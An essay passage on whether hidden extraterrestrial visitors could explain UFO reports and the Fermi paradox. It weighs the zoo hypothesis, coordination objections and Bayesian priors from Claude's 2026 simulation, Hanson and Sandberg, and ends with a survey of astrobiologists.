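But the argument fails for machines that came long ago and stayed. One civilisation that launched self-replicating probes a hundred million years ago could have put a probe around every star, even if no other civilisation has ever existed. We could not infer from a sighting of such a probe today how crowded the Galaxy is. The lack of other evidence for a crowded Galaxy is not a serious difficulty either because, as Crawford says, we have searched too little to expect any.

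### Hidden, yet seen

Under the zoo hypothesis, extraterrestrial visitors hide from us. Perfect hiding would produce no real sightings, so UFO reports can be evidence of hidden visitors only if the hiding sometimes fails or the visitors sometimes let themselves be seen.

| What the visitors do | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Hide perfectly | Only mistaken reports |
| Disguise themselves | Objects that look ordinary |
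| Hide but make mistakes | Occasional real sightings and, eventually, physical proof |
| Relax the hiding on purpose | Whatever they choose to show |
| Do not hide | Frequent encounters with clear records |

Crawford raises the possibility that a civilisation in hiding disguises its activities as natural phenomena. This does not help to explain the striking reports that persuade people, because a successful disguise would lead investigators to a convincing but wrong explanation. AARO would, for example, list a visitor disguised as a weather balloon among its resolved cases, as a balloon. A striking report could still result if the disguise failed, but that would be just another mistake by the visitors.

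Mistakes by hidden visitors would explain real sightings, but there cannot have been many, because no proof has been found. If each mistake had a one in ten chance of leaving proof, the chance of 50 mistakes leaving none would be about 1 in 200. Anyone who believes that visitors are hiding imperfectly must therefore accept either that real sightings are very rare, so nearly all UFO reports are false, or that the visitors are extraordinarily good at removing evidence yet keep letting people see them.

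In 1986, Deardorff published the best-known attempt to combine hidden civilisations with reported sightings. Ćirković describes it as a "leaky" version of the interdict, the Galactic ban on contact with us. He explains that people turn to it because an airtight interdict makes no testable predictions, whereas a leaky one allows some UFOs to be alien craft. He calls this "clearly problematic" but does not elaborate. One difficulty is that a leak of unspecified size can fit almost any number of sightings, so the theory gains little in testability. Another is that the ban would have to fail often enough to produce reports for decades without ever failing completely.

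If the visitors were leaking evidence deliberately, they would decide how much we saw, which would answer the second objection. We would also expect the evidence to be poor. But almost any record would then fit the theory, unless it also predicted that the visitors would gradually show us more. There is little sign of that so far. In its historical review, AARO lists a persistent lack of good data among the common features of investigations before and after 2009.

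Ćirković classes all these ideas as "solipsist" solutions, which hold that other civilisations are not really absent and that our observations mislead us. He lists them roughly from least to most viable, starting with the claim that UFOs are extraterrestrial, which he ranks as less viable than even the special creation of Earth and humanity. He says the weight of evidence is obviously against the UFO claim. He still thinks that ignoring such ideas because of the people associated with them would give "the quacks too much power".

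### Trespassers in the reserve

*Aliens on Earth* (Sobkowicz, 2012) offers a different way of reconciling sightings with a reserve. The paper is dated 1 April and includes a joke thanking unknown monsters from outer space for not kidnapping its author so far, but its argument is worth considering. Sobkowicz tries to explain the odd behaviour of the aliens in popular reports, who come alone or in small groups, abduct people, mutilate cattle and never make diplomatic contact.

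Sobkowicz imagines a million-year-old civilisation that has run out of science to discover and spends its time on its own culture. Perhaps a millionth of that culture deals with the outside universe, and the Earth is a minor part of that. Travel between the stars is slow, so anyone who leaves loses touch with home for good. The few who accept this would be misfits in their own society. The Earth would then resemble a wilderness reserve that law-abiding citizens leave alone but poachers and fugitives sometimes enter, and the strange encounters people report would be with these intruders.

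This avoids the universality objection to visits, because visits would require only a few eccentrics among billions. In a note added three months later, Sobkowicz mentions that a British defence official had considered something similar in 1995. The official found no hard evidence of alien craft but listed military reconnaissance, science and tourism as possible motives if such craft existed.

However, the resemblance between abduction reports and science fiction is easier to explain if the reports borrow from the fiction. Sobkowicz suggests that real encounters may instead have inspired the films and novels, but offers no way to tell which came first. The trespassers would also have to break the rule against entering the reserve while still taking care to leave no proof. In decades of reported abductions, not one has left behind a tool, landed in a city or broadcast a greeting. Although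 one trespasser is enough for a visit, visits stay unproven only if every trespasser takes this care, so the universality objection returns in another form.

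## Why hidden visitors are usually judged less likely

Our searches would find nothing whether the Galaxy were empty or its inhabitants hid perfectly. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore about one, and a failed search does not change the odds. Someone who thought absence ten times as probable as hiding before the first radio search should still think so today. If hiding were imperfect, and visitors had a 20 per cent chance of being detected by now, our failure to detect them would lower the odds in their favour by only a fifth. Estimates of the prior probability of visitors differ far more than that, from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

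### Crossing off the obvious settlers

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did such a calculation in *Where is everybody?* (2026), which the business professor Ethan Mollick commissioned. Claude simulated two million universes, choosing unknowns such as the number of habitable planets at random from wide ranges, and sorted them under seven explanations. It then checked them against four observations: life on Earth began early but humans appeared late, nobody is visibly here, astronomers have found no galaxy where someone is collecting the starlight, and 60 years of radio searches have detected no signals.

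| Explanation | Before the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|
| No one else in the visible universe | 26% | 39% |
| Others elsewhere, but no one else in the Galaxy | 21% | 33% |
| Spreading from another galaxy, but not here yet | 3% | 4% |
| Others in the Galaxy who never left home | 10% | 16% |
| Here, but hard to spot | 3% | 4% |
| Here, and hiding | 1% | 2% |
| Here, and obvious | 36% | Under 1% |

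Nearly all of the change comes from ruling out the last row, in which a civilisation has taken over the Galaxy in a way we could not miss. The other six explanations fit the observations about equally well. Removing the last row's 36 per cent leaves 64, and dividing each remaining figure by 0.64 brings the total back to 100. The 47 per cent for being alone in the Galaxy (the top two rows together) becomes 73 per cent. The 3 per cent for visitors who are hard to spot becomes a little over 4, and the 1 per cent for visitors in hiding becomes nearly 2. Finding nothing has therefore slightly raised the probability of hidden visitors, but it has raised the probability that we are alone in the same proportion, so being alone is still about 47 times as probable as visitors in hiding.

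The result for hidden visitors therefore depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent Claude assigned them at the start. Claude gave a 40 per cent chance to somebody being here, including 36 per cent for settlers we could not miss and 1 per cent for visitors who hide. This split is an assumption about how visitors behave. If Claude had given 20 per cent to hiders and 17 per cent to obvious settlers, the same rescaling would have produced 57 per cent for being alone and 24 per cent for hidden visitors. Being alone would still be more likely, but only about twice as likely as hidden visitors instead of 47 times.

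### Other starting points

Claude says its assumptions, taken together, lean towards an empty Galaxy. When it varied them at random in 400 reruns, the typical chance that we are alone was 56 per cent, and 90 per cent of the runs gave a figure between 26 and 78 per cent. With the assumptions behind several well-known views, the figure ranged from 13 to 94 per cent.

A lower chance that we are alone does not necessarily make hidden visitors much more likely. For someone who is sure that life starts easily, the most likely answer in Claude's model is that other civilisations exist but never left home.

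The rule for reasoning from our own existence matters more than any other assumption. The figures above were calculated by taking our existence as given and inferring nothing from it. If we reason instead as though each of us were a random person from all civilisations, the chance that we are alone falls to 54 per cent, and the chance that others exist but never spread between the stars rises to 45 per cent. That leaves about 1 per cent for all the answers in which anyone has spread between the stars combined, including hidden visitors. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to universes with more observers like us, the chance that we are alone drops below 1 per cent. Others then almost certainly exist, but we cannot tell from this whether they are hiding here or have never travelled.

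### Everything has to go right

One reason to give hidden visitors a low prior is that they require several conditions to hold at once, whereas any one of several obstacles could explain absence. Suppose there are five steps between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that can cross space, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being nearly impossible. The chance that at least one step is nearly impossible, which would leave the Galaxy empty, is 67 per cent. Hidden visitors are possible only in the other 33 per cent of cases, and they must also meet four requirements: arriving before any settlers, keeping the Earth unspoilt, avoiding detection and controlling newcomers. If each requirement has an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, the probability of hidden visitors is 33 per cent divided by 16, or about 2 per cent.

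This argument does lower the probability, but multiplying the chances this way exaggerates the effect if the conditions tend to occur together. A civilisation powerful enough to claim the Earth before anyone else might well be able to meet the other conditions. If claiming the Earth has an even chance and each of the other three conditions then has a 90 per cent chance, the result is 12 per cent instead of 2.

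The number of conditions also depends partly on how finely we divide the scenario. Splitting a hypothesis into 20 steps and giving each an even chance can make it look absurd, but the later steps usually become much more probable once we assume the earlier ones. Visitors could also hide in several different ways, and their total probability is the sum over all of these, so it must be higher than the probability of any single one.

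### One keeper or many

A more specific objection concerns coordination. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) asks why no old civilisation with automated industry beyond its home planet seems to have sent machines here. He lists four possibilities: no such civilisation arose close enough, they spread very thinly, their machines are here but too faint for us to detect, or universal social or ethical rules forbid even quiet probes. He considers the first the cleanest explanation because it does not need "perfect coordination, secrecy, or universal restraint".

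His estimate of the energy a probe needs shows why restraint would have to be universal. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply within hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. With so little energy required, a small minority interested in science or in backing up its knowledge could send probes whatever the majority thought.

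This counts against a pact of silence among many civilisations, but hardly against an unnoticed probe, which requires no pact. Ivliev himself expects successful expansion to consist of small, quiet machines that may be "difficult to distinguish from absence". He treats the lack of any known artefact as evidence that no such civilisation arose within reach of us, but this evidence is weak while most of the Solar System remains unsearched.

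A single civilisation controlling a region also needs less coordination to prevent contact than a pact among many, so Barlow thinks that zones of control weaken some of the usual objections to the zoo hypothesis. Forgan allows that we may live in a region held by a conservative group of civilisations determined to avoid contact, even if the rest of the Galaxy has other rules. But he points out that negotiations among civilisations could end in many ways, only a few of which fit the zoo hypothesis.

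The number of civilisations creates a further difficulty. A single civilisation keeping the zoo is most plausible if only a few have ever arisen, which is itself unlikely on the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use. If millions have arisen, visitors could stay hidden only if civilisations had firm borders or widely agreed to conceal themselves. Crawford doubts that they would agree, and concludes that optimistic values in the Drake equation are probably wrong, most likely because one of the biological steps is very improbable. The need for coordination therefore makes a zoo less likely in a crowded Galaxy. A zoo in a thinly populated Galaxy is improbable mainly because the Galaxy is unlikely to be thinly populated without being empty.

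### Fitting any observation

Critics also complain that the hidden-visitor hypothesis can explain whatever we see. If we find nothing, the visitors are good at hiding. If a pilot films something strange, they made a mistake, and if a probe turns up, they wanted us to find it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu set deliberate concealment aside as untestable, but that is a judgement about which hypotheses are worth working on and has no bearing on which are true. If someone tosses a coin down a deep well, the chance that it landed heads is still one half, even though nobody will ever check.

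Perfect hiding is quite a rigid hypothesis, because it predicts that we will never find anything and a single recognisable probe would refute it. The broader idea of hidden visitors becomes flexible when its supporters switch between versions after seeing the evidence, and this should lower its probability. Suppose we give hidden visitors a probability of 1 per cent, split equally between four versions: they hide perfectly, they try to hide but would have failed by now, they would have begun to reveal themselves by now, or they would have greeted us when we first reached space. We have found nothing, so only perfect hiding survives, and its probability is a quarter of 1 per cent before rescaling. Giving it the full 1 per cent would ignore the failed predictions of the other three versions.

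Sandberg (2021) argues in *UFOs* that a blurry light is hardly evidence for aliens, because it could equally well be a drone, swamp gas or something nobody has thought of. Stealth would explain why the evidence is poor, but it would not make the evidence any better at distinguishing aliens from other causes. He thinks the military footage released by 2021 should at most double the odds of alien visitors, and that even this is probably too generous.

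### Motives and dignity

Many people also give hidden visitors a low prior because they cannot see why anyone would come so far and then hide. Isaac Asimov found it inconceivable that creatures would cross interstellar space only to play games with us for decades. Lane (2025) replies in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* that people who object in this way imagine visitors much like us, who pilot large ships and set out because they had heard of us. He argues that a civilisation with almost any ultimate aim will want to survive and acquire resources, since both help it achieve that aim. It would therefore have reason to study inhabited planets early, stay concealed while doing so, and destroy possible rivals before they became dangerous.

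One plausible motive is enough to rebut the claim that nobody would ever hide. But it does less to make hiding probable, because the same aims could also lead to behaviour that we do not see. A civilisation seeking resources might have mined the asteroids. One that feared rivals could have sterilised the Earth at any time in the past two billion years, though Lane could reply that a living planet was more valuable to it as a source of information.

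Lane also assumes that each civilisation acts as a single agent towards outsiders, whatever its internal divisions, because otherwise there would be too much room for speculation. This makes the theory manageable but rules out a faction contacting us on its own. To show that other civilisations probably exist, he relies on an estimate of at least 2.8 million possible civilisations in the Galaxy. The more there are, the harder it is for any one to keep the others from contacting us.

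Barlow calls the zoo hypothesis "deeply unpopular" and suspects that this is partly because it compromises human dignity. He says the only objection to absence is that it is uninteresting. He offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and the arguments about conditions and coordination would be just as strong if everyone who made them hated the thought of being watched. His suspicion is a problem mainly for people who rely on what scientists believe instead of on their arguments, as Hart did when he set the UFO hypothesis aside, because an idea that scientists find distasteful will be unpopular whether or not it is true.

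### Relatives from the Sun's nursery

Robin Hanson, who proposed the great filter, thinks the prior probability of alien visitors is low but far from negligible. He starts with a difficulty for anyone who believes in them. If civilisations are as rare as the empty sky suggests, the nearest should be much too far away to have reached us, but if they are common, some should have visibly changed the Galaxy.

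Hanson's way out is that we may have close relatives. The Sun formed in a crowded nursery with between 1,000 and 10,000 other stars, and impacts on their young planets threw rocks from one system to another. Perhaps life began on a single, extraordinarily lucky planet, which he calls Eden, and microbes from there reached the nursery and spread through it. One very improbable origin of life could then have led to two civilisations in an otherwise empty region. In 2021 Hanson divided this scenario into four events:

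- Life from elsewhere seeded the Earth while the Sun was still in its nursery.
- One of the Sun's sibling stars produced a long-lived civilisation long before ours.
- That civilisation stopped itself from expanding, and came here long ago to stop us from doing so.
- While it waits, it causes or allows the kind of encounters that people report as UFOs.

He gave each event at least a 10 per cent chance if the earlier ones had happened, which gives the whole scenario at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. He has since put the prior probability that some UFOs are alien at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The last event need not happen if the visitors hide well, so his figures imply at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a sibling civilisation is waiting here.

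In a follow-up, *Panspermia Siblings*, Hanson found the conditions harder to meet than he had thought. Moving life between the stars is perhaps the easiest part. About 30,000 rocks from the young Earth, ejected gently enough for microbes to survive, could have landed on an Earth-like planet around the nearest star if that star was like the Sun. But the Earth had water only after about 160 to 290 million years, and the nursery broke up after 135 to 535 million. Life had to begin or arrive early enough to spread before the nursery broke up, if the Earth had water by then.

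The path from microbes to a civilisation must also have been fairly easy, or the nursery would not have produced two. Hanson gives the example of a nursery of 10,000 stars and three hard steps, each with a one in ten chance of success. If every star had a suitable planet with life on it, ten would produce civilisations. With six such steps, the number Hanson and his colleagues chose for their model of loud civilisations, the expected number falls to 0.01. Finally, since one of the two civilisations would typically arise hundreds of millions of years before the other, a large share of civilisations would have to last that long without expanding. Hanson concluded that the scenario was less likely than he had thought, "though still quite possible".

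His result is also sensitive to small changes in his figures. If each of the four events has a 3 per cent chance instead of 10, the result is less than one in a million. We know so little about alien motives that it is hard to defend 10 per cent for one policy among all those a civilisation might adopt. But the sibling scenario is only one way visitors could be here, and others would add to the total probability.

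In a 2021 bet discussed at Econlib, Hanson staked $10 on alien visitors against $10,000 from the economist Bryan Caplan. He would break even on average if his chance of winning were about 1 in 1,000.

### How low is too low?

Sandberg's prior for alien visitors is about one in a billion, which is at least 100,000 times lower than Hanson's. The estimates are for somewhat different hypotheses:

| Source | Hypothesis | Prior |
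|---|---|---|
| Claude | Visitors are here and hiding | 1 in 100 |
| Hanson | Aliens explain some UFOs | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Sandberg | Aliens are visiting | About 1 in a billion |

Sandberg reasons that intelligent life is very rare, and that if any had arisen it would probably have spread on a cosmic scale and built over the Earth. Rarity alone cannot explain the one-in-a-billion chance he gives to alien visitors. In the calculation he published with Drexler and Ord, the chance that the Galaxy contains another civilisation is still about 0.4 per cent, even given that nobody has settled here permanently. His estimate therefore requires the chance that such a civilisation is visiting us to be about one in four million, which is a very confident claim about the behaviour of beings we know nothing about.

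Sandberg acknowledges that his estimate of one in a billion depends on debatable arguments that could be wrong, and this is a reason to raise it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the arguments fail, and that the right prior would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times his estimate. Keeping the probability near one in a billion therefore requires being almost certain that the arguments are sound.

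Vinding (2023), in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, also argues against an extremely low prior for aliens near the Earth. He thinks the apparent emptiness of the universe is weaker evidence than it looks, because we do not know what share of civilisations would be clearly visible. A moderate number could exist without any being visible to us now. He adds that even if aliens near the Earth are unlikely, the possibility deserves attention because so much would depend on it.

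The difference between these priors would matter if good evidence appeared. Sandberg imagines every television channel showing a green blob that demands to see the UN Secretary-General. He puts the chance of an elaborate prank or his having a psychotic episode at about 1 in 1,000, so the footage would multiply the odds of a real alien by 1,000. With his prior, the probability would still be only one or two in a million, and he would first check whether his friends were seeing the same thing. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same footage would make a real alien as likely as not.

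Hanson thinks the evidence for hidden visitors is already strong enough to take the idea seriously. He compares UFO cases with murder trials. Before anyone testifies, the chance that a particular person murdered another is about one in a million, and juries still convict on ordinary testimony. But we know that murders happen, and courts have long experience of how often witnesses are wrong. Nobody has ever confirmed an alien visit, so we cannot say how often people who report one are right. Many sincere and well-trained observers have mistaken satellites and balloons for something extraordinary.

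### What astrobiologists were asked

Expert opinion may not offer a way round these arguments. In 2024 Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, asked astrobiologists whether they agreed with three statements, each saying that a certain kind of life is likely to exist "somewhere in the universe". For the statement about life of at least a basic kind, they emailed 1,176 people and 521 replied. Response rates for the other two were slightly lower.

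| Likely to exist somewhere in the universe | Agree |
|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind | 86.6% |
| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria | 67.4% |
| Organisms with cognitive abilities at least equal to ours | 58.2% |

Only 10.2 per cent disagreed about intelligent life, and nearly a third were neutral. Among 534 scientists from other fields, who might be less inclined than astrobiologists to favour the subject, 88.4 per cent also agreed about basic life. Vickers and colleagues still think this consensus justifies only moderate confidence, because the evidence behind it is limited.

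None of the three statements mentions the Galaxy, technology or visits. "Somewhere in the universe" includes places so distant that nobody there could ever reach us. After taking the evidence into account, Claude's analysis assigns a third of the total probability to universes in which others exist but none in our Galaxy. Someone who believed we live in such a universe should agree with all three statements and could also be sure that nobody has come here.

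Press coverage can hide this distinction. Hughes (2026), in *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here’s what convinced them*, reports the survey beneath a picture of a UFO shining a beam of light. The article describes the 58.2 per cent agreement about intelligent life as agreement about "complex or intelligent life", although agreement about complex life was nine points higher. Its figures are about existence, but a reader could easily conclude that most experts believe aliens have visited Earth.

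The survey also does not show that most experts reject the idea of hidden visitors, because Vickers and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between an empty Galaxy and a hidden presence. The evidence that specialists usually judge hidden visitors less likely comes from individual authors' published arguments and from impressions, such as Barlow's, of what their colleagues dislike.
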